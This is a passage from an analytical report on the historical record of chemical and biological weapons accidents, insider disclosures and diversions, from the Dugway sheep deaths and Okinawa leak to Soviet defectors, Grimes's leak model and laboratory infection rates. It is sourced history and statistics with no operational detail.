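On 13 March 1968 the staff fired an artillery shell containing nerve agent, burned about 160 gallons of nerve agent in an open pit, and sprayed 320 gallons of VX from a jet over a target about 27 miles west of Skull Valley, where ranchers grazed sheep. VX is an oily nerve agent that stays toxic for days, and a drop on the skin can kill. *Army: Nerve Agent Near Dead Utah Sheep in '68* (Woolf, 1998) cites later accounts that one of the jet's tanks malfunctioned and kept spraying as the plane climbed away. The wind then shifted and could have carried the VX over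 the flocks. The Defense Department suggested that a rain shower had washed the agent onto the grass.

The sheep began to sicken the next day. Utah Farm Bureau News' *We may have killed those ewes and rams* (1968) gives a day-by-day account. The Basque herders spoke little English and had trouble explaining the problem to their employer. By about 18 March a federal agricultural investigator had suggested to Alvin Hatch, whose ranch had most of the sick sheep, that an organophosphate might have killed them. Organophosphates include both nerve agents and common insecticides. Hatch asked Dugway whether it had been testing nerve gas, and its staff assured him that no test there could have harmed his sheep. Army personnel also said that they had run no recent hazardous tests and were "definitely not responsible", according to Axios' *Flashback* (2024).

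The denial lasted until 21 March. Frank Moss, a senator for Utah, asked the Pentagon what Dugway had been testing, and it sent his office a report on all three operations, which his staff gave to the press. Pentagon officials then tried to withdraw the report as "for official use only", but Moss's press assistant replied that it had no such marking. That day, officials at Dugway were telling Hatch and several reporters that the tests could not possibly have harmed any form of life. By the time the visitors got back to Salt Lake City, radio and television stations were reporting the news from Moss's office. Ranchers later said that the denials had deprived them of the chance to treat their animals.

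Brigadier General William Stone, who led the army's investigation, told Utah's members of Congress on 25 March that the army was "highly suspect". Tests had found low levels of cholinesterase, the enzyme that nerve agents block, in both live and dead sheep. The National Communicable Disease Center in Atlanta then compared samples from the sheep and their pasture with a chemical the army supplied. According to Smithsonian magazine's *How the Death of 6,000 Sheep Spurred the American Debate*, the center concluded that the two were identical. On 18 April the Defense Department conceded that the evidence pointed to the army's involvement, but said too many questions remained to place the blame. The Press' *Death Of Sheep* (1968) reported that a few days later the army told Moss a wind shift could have carried small quantities of the agent into the valley.

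The most direct evidence stayed in army files for decades. In 1970 researchers at Edgewood Arsenal, a chemical weapons center in Maryland, wrote that they had found VX in snow and grass samples that reached them about three weeks after the deaths, and called the evidence "incontrovertible". In 1972 Edgewood researchers fed sheep grass contaminated with VX, and the animals developed the symptoms seen in Skull Valley. Sheep that ate grass treated with common insecticides developed different symptoms. The army declassified the 1970 report in 1978 but apparently never circulated it outside the military, and the public learned of it only when Woolf wrote about it in the Salt Lake Tribune. Dugway's commander at the time, Colonel John Como, responded that the army "did not, and still doesn't, accept responsibility" and conceded only that the test "may have" contributed.

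Al Mauroni, who directed a US Air Force center on unconventional weapons, disputes that VX killed the sheep. In an article for the Modern War Institute (2018), he writes that Dugway's scientists accounted for 98 percent of the VX they had sprayed. He argues that the missing five gallons or so would have had to cross a mountain range and poison only sheep. He adds that army scientists gave VX to sheep and did not see the same symptoms, and mentions a rival theory that ranchers had illegally sprayed an organophosphate on nearby fields.

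The evidence from Edgewood and Atlanta outweighs these objections. Mauroni does not discuss the VX in the snow and grass, which a farm chemical cannot explain, or the 1972 feeding experiment, which contradicts his point about symptoms. People also found a few dead birds and rabbits, so sheep were not the only victims. Sheep probably suffered most because they ate contaminated grass and snow.

His figure of 98 percent is doubtful too. Deseret News' *Lethal Breeze* quotes an army summary estimating that 44 to 73 percent of the agent landed within a mile of the jet's release line. The other 27 to 56 percent, or roughly 86 to 179 gallons, traveled farther. Much of that probably came down on the range, and nobody knows how much reached the sheep.

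The army paid for 6,249 sheep, of which ranchers said the agent had killed 4,372 and disabled 1,877 that then had to be shot. The usual figure for the dead is 6,400, including in Utah History to Go's *Chemical Weapons Testing Created Controversy at Dugway*, but Dugway's safety office counted 3,843. Doctors examined shepherds and other people in the area, and military experts reported no sign of nerve-agent illness. The rancher Ray Peck later said that members of his family had developed nervous-system ailments, and later reviewers judged the army's medical tests inconclusive. By the grades used for the biological cases, the release is confirmed, the tank malfunction is probable, and the harm to people is alleged.

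One known release in at least 1,100 tests would be a rate of about 0.1 percent per test, but the true rate could be higher. In answers to Moss printed in Utah Farm Bureau News, Stone wrote that Dugway had successfully conducted more than a hundred spray trials with nerve agents since 1953. He acknowledged that accidents had exposed field crews, though not seriously. He also wrote that there was no evidence that a toxic cloud had ever left the range, but a cloud that drifted over empty desert might have gone unnoticed.

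The sheep deaths helped lead Congress to restrict open-air testing in November 1969. Richard McCarthy, a congressman from New York, had seen an NBC program about them that February, and from May he pressed for hearings on the whole chemical program. The new law still allowed an open-air test if the defense secretary declared it necessary for national security, the surgeon general reviewed it, and the president gave Congress thirty days' notice.

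### Okinawa, 1969

While McCarthy was pursuing the subject, an accident revealed that the United States was also keeping chemical weapons overseas. The United States administered the Japanese island of Okinawa until 1972, and its army stored nerve and mustard agents there at the Chibana Ammunition Depot. According to *Operation Red Hat*, guards tightly controlled access. To detect leaks, the depot kept caged rabbits in its bunkers and let a herd of goats roam the grounds. The rabbits' pupils would shrink if nerve agent leaked.

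On 8 July 1969, nerve agent leaked on Okinawa while soldiers were sandblasting old paint off 500-pound bombs filled with it. The leak exposed 23 soldiers and one American civilian, none of whom died. Daniel Plemons, who was 19 and on the team, recounts in *I was exposed to nerve agent on Okinawa* (2019) that after they had finished about 25 bombs, he had trouble breathing and his sight became strange. He blamed the dust and stepped outside. When he went back in, everybody had gone. He found them behind the building, where they shouted at him to inject his antidote. Plemons blames the exposure for lasting illness, but he has never seen the results of his blood tests, which he says the military classified as secret.

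The Wall Street Journal broke the story ten days later. The US military confirmed only then that it had poison gas on the island, according to Ryukyu Shimpo (2011), an Okinawan newspaper. Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, later told the Japanese politician Yasuhiro Nakasone that the weapons had arrived in 1962 to deter North Korea, according to a diplomatic cable reported by The Japan Times (2015). Washington had believed that North Korea had chemical arms of its own, but no longer believed this when the two men spoke.

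There is no evidence that gas crossed the depot's fence that day, so the accident counts as a worker exposure and the news about the stockpile as a disclosure. In 1971, investigators for the island's government speculated that the depot had been exposing its neighbors since the 1960s, citing complaints of eye pain and coughing and the unexplained withering of plants.

Removing the weapons took two years, largely because nobody else wanted them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed Guam, whose governor objected, and the Pentagon then chose Oregon, whose governor ordered a lawsuit, according to *CW & BR in Okinawa*, the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's list of Laird's papers. In May 1970 Okinawa's legislature unanimously demanded immediate removal. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told Nixon in *Delay of Chemical Weapons Removal from Okinawa* that the legislature had noted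 that Okinawans had to endure what people in Washington and Oregon would not accept. The Senate then voted 51 to 40 to bar the weapons from the United States.

The Pentagon finally settled on Johnston Island, an American atoll in the Pacific, and planned a "token" first shipment of about 1 percent of the 13,000 tons. In *Shipment of Chemical Munitions from Okinawa*, Kissinger advised against the token shipment, partly because the issue had gone "relatively quiet" and two shipments would stir up the debate twice. Most of the weapons left in 1971. According to a footnote to Kissinger's *Relocation of Chemical Munitions from Okinawa to Johnston Island*, the last of them left in September, by a new route because Okinawans objected that the first one passed near populated areas.

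### Bari, 1943

Secrecy may have kept some sheep at Dugway from being treated, and it did keep people from being treated after an air raid on Bari, a port in southern Italy that supplied the Allied armies. On 2 December 1943, 105 German bombers attacked the harbor. They destroyed several ships, including the *John Harvey*, an American freighter with a secret cargo of mustard-gas bombs, which the Allies wanted at hand in case Germany used gas first. Hardly anyone in the port knew about the cargo, and the men on board who did know died with the ship.

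Mustard agent mixed with the oil on the water, and sailors swam through it. Its burns take hours to appear, and hospital staff had no reason to suspect gas, so they treated the survivors for shock and cold and left many wrapped in blankets in their oily clothes. Washing the men and changing their clothes immediately would have spared many of them the worst injuries. By the next day patients had blisters and swollen eyes, and some began to die without an obvious cause.

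Allied headquarters sent Stewart Alexander, an American army doctor who had trained in chemical warfare. He recognized the signs of mustard gas, although the British port authorities would not confirm that any had been there. He worked out where the victims had been in the harbor, and the pattern pointed to the *John Harvey*. More than 600 servicemen and merchant sailors needed hospital treatment for mustard exposure, and 83 of them had died by the end of the month. Nobody made a reliable count of the civilian victims.

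On Winston Churchill's orders, British records described the injuries as burns from enemy action. The American chiefs of staff acknowledged the accident in February 1944, but the detailed records stayed secret until 1959, and the British government admitted to surviving sailors only in the 1980s that they had been exposed. The release is confirmed and belongs in any account of the harm that secrecy can do, but it does not belong in a peacetime accident rate because an air raid caused it.

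### Moscow, 1987

The Soviet chemical program has left far fewer accident reports than the American one, although its declared stockpile was larger. The best-known accident injured one researcher, Andrei Zheleznyakov. In May 1987 he was working in a Moscow laboratory on one of the Novichok agents, a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. The ventilation failed and he breathed in a small amount. He was unconscious for about ten days and spent months in treatment. He never recovered his health and died about five years after the accident.

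The accident became public after Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist at the same institute, revealed the Novichok program in 1992. Zheleznyakov also gave his own account, so the case is probable, though the two men were colleagues and not fully independent witnesses. It counts as a worker exposure, since nothing suggests that the agent left the building.

### Leaking weapons and disposal plants

The US military recorded many more faults in its stored weapons than the famous accidents suggest. By the end of the 1960s, it had found 21,000 leaking bomb clusters at the Rocky Mountain Arsenal in Denver, according to Smithsonian magazine. A top-secret 1970 list of almost 290,000 weapons at Chibana classed nearly 29,000 rockets, or about one weapon in ten, as "defects". Those rockets held about 85,000 kilograms of sarin and VX.

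Defective rockets do not necessarily leak. A May 1970 safety survey of the weapons on Okinawa found them generally safe, with some notable exceptions. But that September, fourteen months after the leak, Laird was still asking the army to verify the number of defective munitions. Disposal records were worse. Between 1961 and 1969 the military dumped hundreds of thousands of tons of old chemical weapons at sea without recording exactly where or how many, so any leaks from them cannot be counted.

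Reporting improved when the United States began destroying its stockpile in 1990, at a plant on Johnston Island. Instruments at the plants sampled the air for traces of agent, and the army had to report accidents. In May 2000 a plant at Tooele, in Utah, released sarin through its smokestack, but too little to harm people nearby. In July 2002 a worker at the same plant was exposed to sarin during maintenance, and the army stopped destroying weapons there for months. Neither accident killed anyone, and probably neither would have become public in a secret program.

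### Comparison with the biological record

The chemical releases stayed local. The agent from Dugway killed animals about 27 miles from the target, and the deaths then stopped. The anthrax at Sverdlovsk also stayed local, but the smallpox at Aralsk spread from person to person until health workers contained it.

Chemical releases were also easier to trace. The sheep fell ill the day after the test, and investigators could compare what they found with the army's own supply. Outside scientists took thirteen years to establish the cause of the anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk.

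The delays before disclosure are harder to interpret. The Dugway test became public after eight days and the Okinawa leak after ten, while most of the biological cases took decades. But both of those accidents were American, and most of the biological ones were Soviet. The one Soviet chemical accident here took about five years to become public, so part of the difference probably comes from the government involved and not the type of weapon. Visible harm matters as well. Britain, which also had a free press, kept the plague test near the trawler *Carella* secret for about fifty years, but nobody aboard had fallen ill, whereas the Dugway test left thousands of dead sheep next to a public road, which was much harder to hide.

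The absence of Soviet depots and test ranges from the table is therefore weak evidence that they were safe. Russia eventually declared a much larger stockpile than the United States did, and a stockpile that size must have leaked.

The columns are the same as in the table of biological cases.

| Date | Program | Agent | Cause and grade | Harm | How it became known | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
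| 1943 | American | Mustard | Air raid on a ship with a secret cargo; confirmed | At least 83 deaths, civilian toll unknown | American statement, 1944 | About 2 months; records secret until 1959 |
| 1968 | American | VX | Spray test drifted off the range; release confirmed, tank malfunction probable | About 6,000 sheep; human illness alleged | Pentagon report that a senator's staff released | 8 days; 30 years for the Edgewood findings |
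| 1969 | American | Nerve agent | Leak during maintenance of bombs, worker exposure only; confirmed | 24 people exposed, no deaths | Wall Street Journal | 10 days |
| 1987 | Soviet | Novichok agent | Ventilation failure, worker exposure only; probable | 1 researcher disabled, who later died | Former insiders | About 5 years |
| 2000 | American, disposal | Sarin | Release through a plant's smokestack; confirmed | None | Routine reporting | Days |
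| 2002 | American, disposal | Sarin | Maintenance accident, worker exposure only; confirmed | 1 worker exposed | Routine reporting | Days |

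## Defections, leaks and insider thefts

The public knows about several of the Soviet accidents only because insiders talked. The documentation is good enough to date and grade four disclosures by insiders and two diversions of material.

### Vladimir Pasechnik, 1989

Vladimir Pasechnik directed an institute in Leningrad that was one of Biopreparat's four main research centers, according to a University of Maryland (2013) presentation. On a visit to France in October 1989, he walked into the British embassy in Paris and asked for asylum. British intelligence confirmed his identity, flew him to England within hours and questioned him in a safe house over several years, according to *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Zilinskas, 2006). Pasechnik later said he wanted the West to know what the institutes were doing. He told the British that Biopreparat was using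 genetic engineering to make new pathogens for weapons. Western agencies had suspected a Soviet program since the Sverdlovsk outbreak, but he showed that it was ten times larger than they had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

The Soviet leadership ordered the creation of Biopreparat in 1971, and by 1989 it had been operating on a large scale for about fifteen years. Most of the staff could not have revealed much, because officials covered each secret activity with a "legend", a story that presented it as peaceful or defensive work. Staff in the secret laboratories had to attend KGB briefings, where officers told them that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some of the scientists Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed had found these briefings crude.

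At first Pasechnik's disclosure changed very little in Moscow. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman 2010) uses internal documents to trace the argument among Soviet officials. In January 1990 the foreign ministry proposed telling the West that an investigation of the Sverdlovsk accident was under way. The defense minister objected that there had been no accident and that exchanging information would contradict earlier denials, and the foreign ministry backed down the next day. The British and American ambassadors delivered a formal protest on 14 May, though Leitenberg puts the first joint approach in March. On 1 August Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, was still telling his American counterpart, "We have no biological weapons." Western experts visited some of the sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious than before.

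The British and American governments also kept quiet. The Spectator (1993) reported in January of that year that the British press had never before mentioned Pasechnik's name. For more than two years, then, two rival governments knew about the disclosure but the public did not. It is hard to say how much the disclosure contributed to the end of the program, because Gorbachev had approved a secret decree in 1987 to scale the work down gradually, and Boris Yeltsin banned it only after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

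### Ken Alibek, 1992

Alibek's rank let him know more about the program than Pasechnik had. He told Congress that he had spent four years as Biopreparat's first deputy director, responsible for 40 facilities (*Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek*, 1999). According to his memoir, he visited former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation in December 1991 and realized that the KGB's claim of a continuing American program was false. He left for the United States the following fall.

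By the time Alibek defected, Yeltsin had already admitted the main secret, that the program existed. Alibek added a detailed account of its organization, the agents it had worked on and the quantities it could produce, none of which the Russian government has published. His defection counts as a second disclosure.

He was less reliable on matters outside his own job. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Selling the threat of bioterrorism* (2007), he said that Russian specialists had gone to Iraq and North Korea and that both countries might have obtained anthrax and smallpox. In his testimony he called his information about a visit to North Korea "unconfirmed". American investigators found no smallpox in Iraq after the 2003 invasion.

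The count of two disclosures from the Soviet biological program is a minimum, because the Federation of American Scientists mentions other defectors whose names remain secret. Zilinskas wrote in 2006 that nobody from the Ministry of Defense had yet spoken truthfully about the ministry's own, more secret part of the work.

### Vil Mirzayanov, 1991 to 1992

Vil Mirzayanov ran the department that protected the Novichok institute in Moscow from foreign technical espionage, so he had to know what it was hiding. The Soviet Union was negotiating a ban on chemical weapons while the institute kept developing new ones. Mirzayanov joined Russia's new democratic movement, and the institute fired him for his political activities, according to *The scientist who leaked Russia's Novichok 'conspiracy'* in Arab News.

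Mirzayanov published his first article in a Moscow newspaper in October 1991, and hardly anyone noticed. In September 1992 he and another chemist, Lev Fyodorov, wrote a second one and visited the Moscow office of the Baltimore Sun, whose correspondent later retold the story (NDTV, 2018). The second article drew attention abroad, and the security service arrested Mirzayanov on 22 October. The Novichok work had stayed secret for about twenty years.

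Government officials would not confirm that the program existed, but they told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that such work would break no formal pledge, because nobody had yet signed the treaty. According to *Post Soviet Sakharovs*, an article in the journal Demokratizatsiya, the prime minister then signed a secret decree that made Mirzayanov's revelations a crime after the fact. The authorities also pursued Vladimir Petrenko, a local councilor and environmental activist who had talked about chemical weapons, and Vladimir Uglev, a chemist who had supported Mirzayanov, expected to be next. Mirzayanov was jailed twice, but in March 1994 the chief prosecutor dropped all charges against him. David Wise attributed this largely to Western pressure in a New York Times article that a senator placed in the Congressional Record (1994).

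The treaty's lists of controlled chemicals left out the Novichok agents despite the disclosure, and Mirzayanov blamed Russian secrecy for the omission. Member states added the agents only in 2019, the year after someone used one to try to murder Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England. In 2018 the Russian foreign ministry was still denying that Novichok existed, according to Proekt, a Russian investigative outlet.

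### Hussein Kamel, 1995

Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein, ran Iraq's military industries, including its biological and chemical weapons programs. He fled to Jordan in August 1995 after a feud in the ruling family. By then, United Nations inspectors had been searching Iraq for four years, and the biological program had started in earnest about ten years earlier. The inspectors had noticed that Iraq had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use. In July 1995, Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin in bulk but denied putting them into weapons.

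Iraqi officials evidently expected Kamel to tell the inspectors everything, and they tried to disclose information before he did. They blamed him for the concealment and led the inspectors to his chicken farm, which held more than half a million pages of documents. They also admitted that Iraq had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. Much of the new information therefore came from the government he had left.

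Kamel also told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its weapons in 1991, on his orders. American officials often cited his defection as evidence that Iraq hid weapons, but this part of his account stayed confidential until early 2003. It proved largely right, since investigators found no stockpiles after the invasion. Kamel had returned to Iraq in February 1996 with a promise of pardon, and gunmen killed him within days.

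### Material that insiders took out

Ivan Kivelidi, a Moscow banker, and his secretary, Zara Ismailova, died in August 1995 after someone put a Novichok agent on his office telephone. Leonid Rink, a chemist at a branch of the Novichok institute, told investigators that he had kept some of the agent and sold it. He received a one-year suspended sentence, and in 2007 a court convicted Kivelidi's business partner of the murder. The diversion counts as confirmed because of Rink's admission and the court case. The security service, which had jailed another chemist who wrote about the agents, missed Rink's sale, and no public record suggests that the institute had noticed anything missing.

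In September and October 2001 somebody mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American news organizations and two senators. Five people died and seventeen others fell ill. The FBI spent years investigating Steven Hatfill, a former army scientist who was not involved and who later won a settlement worth about $5.8 million. It then turned to Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the army's institute for infectious diseases at Fort Detrick. Ivins died by suicide in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, and the FBI concluded that he had carried out the attacks alone.

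The genetic evidence against Ivins rested on four rare variants in the mailed spores. Investigators collected more than a thousand samples of the same strain from laboratories, found all four variants in only eight, and traced those eight to a flask in Ivins's care. The National Research Council, which reviewed the science in 2011 at the FBI's request, agreed that this was consistent with the flask being the source. But it concluded that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from, partly because the same variants could have arisen independently in another culture. Ivins's colleagues could also have had access to material from the flask, as could staff at another laboratory that had received some of it. The FBI had other evidence, including unexplained late nights Ivins spent in the laboratory before the mailings, but the case never went to trial.

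The diversion therefore counts as probable. Ivins worked on vaccines, and the American weapons program had ended three decades earlier, so the case falls outside that program. It still shows that staff can take dangerous material from a state laboratory without anyone noticing. Like the nerve agent in Moscow, the spores attracted attention only because they killed people. Someone who took material and never used it would probably have gone undetected, so the public record probably includes a smaller share of diversions than of disclosures.

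| Date | Insider | What came out | Kind and grade | How long the secret had held | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Pasechnik | Scale of the Soviet biological program | Disclosure, confirmed | About 15 years | Western protest in 1990, site visits in 1991 |
| 1991–92 | Mirzayanov | Novichok nerve agents | Disclosure, confirmed | About 20 years | His arrest; treaty controls in 2019 |
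| 1992 | Alibek | Staff, sites and agents of the Soviet biological program | Disclosure, confirmed | Russia had already admitted the program | Detailed public account |
| 1995 | Kamel | Iraq's biological weapons | Disclosure, confirmed | About 10 years | Iraq handed over its documents |
| 1995 | Rink | Novichok agent | Diversion, confirmed | Not applicable | 2 deaths |
| 2001 | Ivins, according to the FBI | Anthrax spores | Diversion, probable | Not applicable | 5 deaths, 17 illnesses |

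### The Manhattan Project

Six cases from three countries are too few to give a rate. The Manhattan Project is a useful comparison because its security officers kept count. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* summarizes their official history, which lists more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorized people, along with about 100 suspected cases of espionage and 200 of sabotage.

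Most leaks from the Manhattan Project seem to have been careless talk. In 1943 several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the energy in tiny quantities of uranium-235, and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. When employees broke the rules, security officers usually reprimanded them and explained the Espionage Act. According to one history of the project, people kept its secrets more out of patriotism and loyalty to the troops than out of fear of punishment.

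The project employed about 125,000 people at its height. If the 1,500 cases were spread over three years, the rate was about 4 per thousand person-years. This figure is rough because the workforce changed constantly and some of the people who talked had never worked on the project.

The Manhattan Project kept the bomb secret from the public, Germany and Japan until August 1945, but not from the Soviet Union, which was then an ally. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had come with the British team, and Ted Hall, the project's youngest physicist, each gave Soviet intelligence the design of the plutonium bomb. Neither knew the other was spying. Receiving the design twice reassured Soviet leaders that it was not American disinformation, and their first bomb, tested in August 1949, was a copy. Other spies passed on plans of the uranium plant at Oak Ridge and data on plutonium. Fewer than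 one employee in a thousand was a spy, but together the spies handed over about 10,000 pages.

Money mattered little to most of them. Fuchs was a communist who had fled the Nazis. Hall, also a communist, told his Soviet contact that the Soviet Union should not have to face blackmail at a peace conference.

Historians disagree about how much time the spies saved. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), reports estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without them, which implies a saving of two to three years. Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), argues that Soviet scientists checked the stolen data so laboriously that they may have saved no time, though he accepts that they avoided much uncertainty. Holloway's estimate is more plausible, because checking a working design should take less time than inventing one. The design was also particularly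 useful because the Western allies had bought up most of the best uranium ore, and the ore left to the Soviet Union was better suited to making plutonium than to the simpler uranium bomb.

Security officers missed the most damaging spies. The FBI and army intelligence shared responsibility for counterintelligence and distrusted each other. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, said after the war that his security staff had concentrated on leaks and indiscretions rather than disloyalty. American codebreakers identified Fuchs from Soviet cables in 1949, four years after he had handed over the design. The same cables exposed Hall, but he never faced trial because the government would not reveal its codebreaking in court. The public learned about him only in the 1990s. Historians did not publicly identify Oscar Seborer, another spy at the bomb laboratory, until 2019. Even for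 a program with good records, the list of known spies was incomplete for more than seventy years.

### Grimes's model of leaks

Grimes (2016), a researcher at Oxford, tried to put a number on the chance that an insider exposes a secret. His paper, *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, asks whether huge conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, could last. It assumes that each of *N* people who know a secret has the same small chance, *p*, of exposing it in any year, whether deliberately or by accident. The chance that all of them keep it for a year is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one does not is

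φ = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

If φ stays the same from year to year, the chance that the secret is out within *t* years is

*L* = 1 − e^(−φ*t*).

Grimes estimated *p* from three exposed secrets, assuming that each had a 50 percent chance of coming out by the time it did. The first was PRISM, the US National Security Agency (NSA) surveillance program that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 after about six years of secrecy. The agency had 30,000 staff. Setting *L* to one half gives φ = 0.693/6, or about 0.116 a year, and *p* = 4.09 × 10⁻⁶, about 4 in a million per person-year. The Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated, gave almost the same value. The third secret, a scandal over unsound forensic work at the FBI's laboratory, gave a value 60 times higher. Grimes used the lowest of the three values to favor the conspirators.

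For a program with 30,000 staff, the lowest value gives 30,000 × 4.09 × 10⁻⁶, or about 0.12 disclosures a year, which is about one every eight years. Grimes derived that value from the PRISM case, at an agency with 30,000 staff, so the result only restates that case and is not a separate prediction for a program the size of Biopreparat.

Three days after the paper appeared, a reader posting as nmrqip (2016) reported a *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* on the journal's website. Grimes had also modeled conspiracies whose members gradually die, and had put the changing value of φ into a formula that is valid only when φ is constant. In some of his graphs, the chance that the secret was already out went down over time. The reader compared this to dead patients coming back to life. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced φ*t* with the sum of φ over all the years up to *t*, written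 as an integral:

*L* = 1 − e^(−∫φ(*t*)d*t*).

The results for groups of constant size, including the estimates of *p*, did not change. Grimes used the corrected formula in a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*.

Another flaw is that Grimes calls φ the expected number of leaks per year, but his formula gives the probability of at least one, which can't exceed 1. This hardly matters for a program of 30,000, but it means that in his model even an infinitely large conspiracy would take three years to reach a 95 percent chance of exposure.

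The data are a more serious problem. One commenter on the journal's website objected that nobody could get a general value of *p* from three cases when the value for one was more than 50 times higher than for the others. A rate can't be estimated precisely from a single case. If exposures happen at random, a six-year wait like PRISM's is compatible, at the 95 percent level, with anything from one exposure every 1.6 years to one every 237 years.

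Hagen (2022), an independent scholar who thinks academics dismiss conspiracy theories too readily, raises other objections in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* Grimes sampled only secrets that came out, which makes *p* too high. He also counted every agency employee as knowing the secret, although far fewer did, which makes *p* too low. Nobody knows how large either error is or whether they cancel out.

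Hagen also disputes the assumption that a single leak is enough to expose a secret. Three other insiders had talked about NSA surveillance before Snowden did, but little happened, partly because they didn't bring documents. Two cases from the weapons programs support this objection. Mirzayanov's first article had almost no effect, and the Soviet program continued for more than two years after Pasechnik's disclosure.

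Hagen's final argument, which he calls a simple proof, is weaker. The Tuskegee study ran for forty years from 1932, but Grimes counted only from 1947, when the researchers were withholding a cure. Hagen concludes that large conspiracies can clearly last for decades, so the model must be wrong. But under the model, with Grimes's own *p* and his figure of 6,700 insiders, about a third of such secrets would survive forty years. Counting from 1932 does lower the estimate of *p*, as the table shows. The rows for PRISM, Tuskegee from 1947 and the FBI are Grimes's, and the other two apply his method to different dates and to Biopreparat.

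| Secret | People counted | Years before exposure | *p*, in millionths per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA surveillance (PRISM) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
| Tuskegee study, from 1947 | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
| Tuskegee study, from 1932 | 6,700 | 40 | 2.6 |
| FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 |
| Biopreparat | 30,000 | 15 | 1.6 |

Biopreparat kept its secret from Western governments for about fifteen years, nearly twice the eight-year average that Grimes's value implies. The model gives a program of that size an 18 percent chance of staying secret for fifteen years, so Biopreparat's record is not enough to refute it. Counting everyone in the Soviet program, about 60,000 people by Alibek's estimate, lowers the chance to about 4 percent. If only 3,000 people understood what the work was for, the chance rises to 83 percent. The cover stories were meant to keep that number small, and nobody outside Russia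 knows how large it was.

For a program with 30,000 staff, a reasonable starting estimate is one disclosure every eight to fifteen years that is serious enough to reveal the program to a rival government or the public. The true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. Lesser leaks are far more common, and at the Manhattan Project's rate, 30,000 people would produce about 120 of them a year.

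## Accident rates per worker and per laboratory

Secret programs rarely published how many of their workers fell ill, so people usually estimate their accident rates with figures from open laboratories. Most estimates rest on two American rates, both for laboratories at biosafety level 3 (BSL-3). This is the second highest of four levels, and staff there handle germs that can cause serious disease when inhaled. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) used both rates in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, which argued for a pause in US funding of experiments that might make influenza and similar viruses spread more easily.

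### The two American rates

Laboratories that work with "select agents", the germs and toxins that the US government regulates most strictly, had 4 infections from 2004 to 2010. They operated for fewer than 2,044 laboratory-years in that period, so the rate was at least 0.2 percent per laboratory per year. Workers at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) had 3 infections in 634,500 hours of work between 1982 and 2003. At 2,000 hours a year for a full-time worker, those hours equal 317 person-years, so the rate was about one infection per 100 person-years.

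The laboratory rate comes from reports to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which also published figures per worker. According to CIDRAP's *Select-agent safety reports find little public health risk* (2013), the CDC counted 11 infections among workers with approved access, who numbered about 10,000 each year. That averages 1.6 infections per 10,000 workers a year, about one-sixtieth of the NIAID rate.

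Much of the gap comes from what each institution counted. The CDC counted everyone with approved access, including people who seldom went into the laboratory. NIAID counted only hours spent at the bench or with animals, so someone who spent 200 hours a year on that work would count as one worker in the CDC's figures and a tenth of a worker in NIAID's.

NIAID also counted infections without symptoms. The *NBAF Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (2008), which the US government prepared for a new animal-disease laboratory, includes the original table, which shows that only one of the three infected workers fell ill. The other two had no symptoms, and usually only a blood test can detect such infections. Counting only the illness gives one case per 317 person-years, still about twenty times the CDC's rate.

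The CDC also depended on laboratories to report their own accidents. Laboratories sent in 16 reports in the first year and 269 in 2010. The CDC thought the rise probably reflected better outreach and education about the duty to report. Some infections in the early years probably went unreported.

The NIAID rate is also uncertain because it is based on only three infections. If infections happen at random, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from one infection per 36 person-years to one per 500.

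Lipsitch and Inglesby acknowledge another problem with the 0.2 percent figure. It counts only infections at BSL-3 but divides them by a total that includes registered organizations working at other levels, so the true rate for BSL-3 is higher. Each "laboratory" in the calculation is also a whole institution. The denominator is about 290 organizations a year, whereas the National Academies' *United States High-Containment Biological Labs and Regulations* lists 1,495 registered laboratories in 2010. The average organization therefore had about five laboratories and 34 approved workers, and the rate for a single room or research group would be several times lower.

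The table gives the worker records in the same unit. The partial BSL-3 rooms at NIAID had some but not all of the precautions of a full BSL-3 laboratory.

| Record | Infections | Person-years | Infections per 100 person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved workers in the US select agent program, 2004–2010 | 11 | About 70,000 | 0.016 |
| NIAID, BSL-3 rooms, 1982–2003 | 3 (2 silent) | 317 | 0.95 |
| NIAID, BSL-3 and partial BSL-3 rooms, 1982–2003 | 5 (4 silent) | 1,595 | 0.31 |
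| BSL-4 laboratories at three institutes, 1972–2003 | 0 | 252 | 0, but possibly up to 1.2 |

The BSL-4 record shows no infections, but it covers only 252 person-years, too few to establish much about the true rate. When no infections occur in *n* person-years, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n*. At NIAID's BSL-3 rate, 252 person-years would produce 2.4 infections on average, with a 9 percent chance of none.

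### Shulman's calculation

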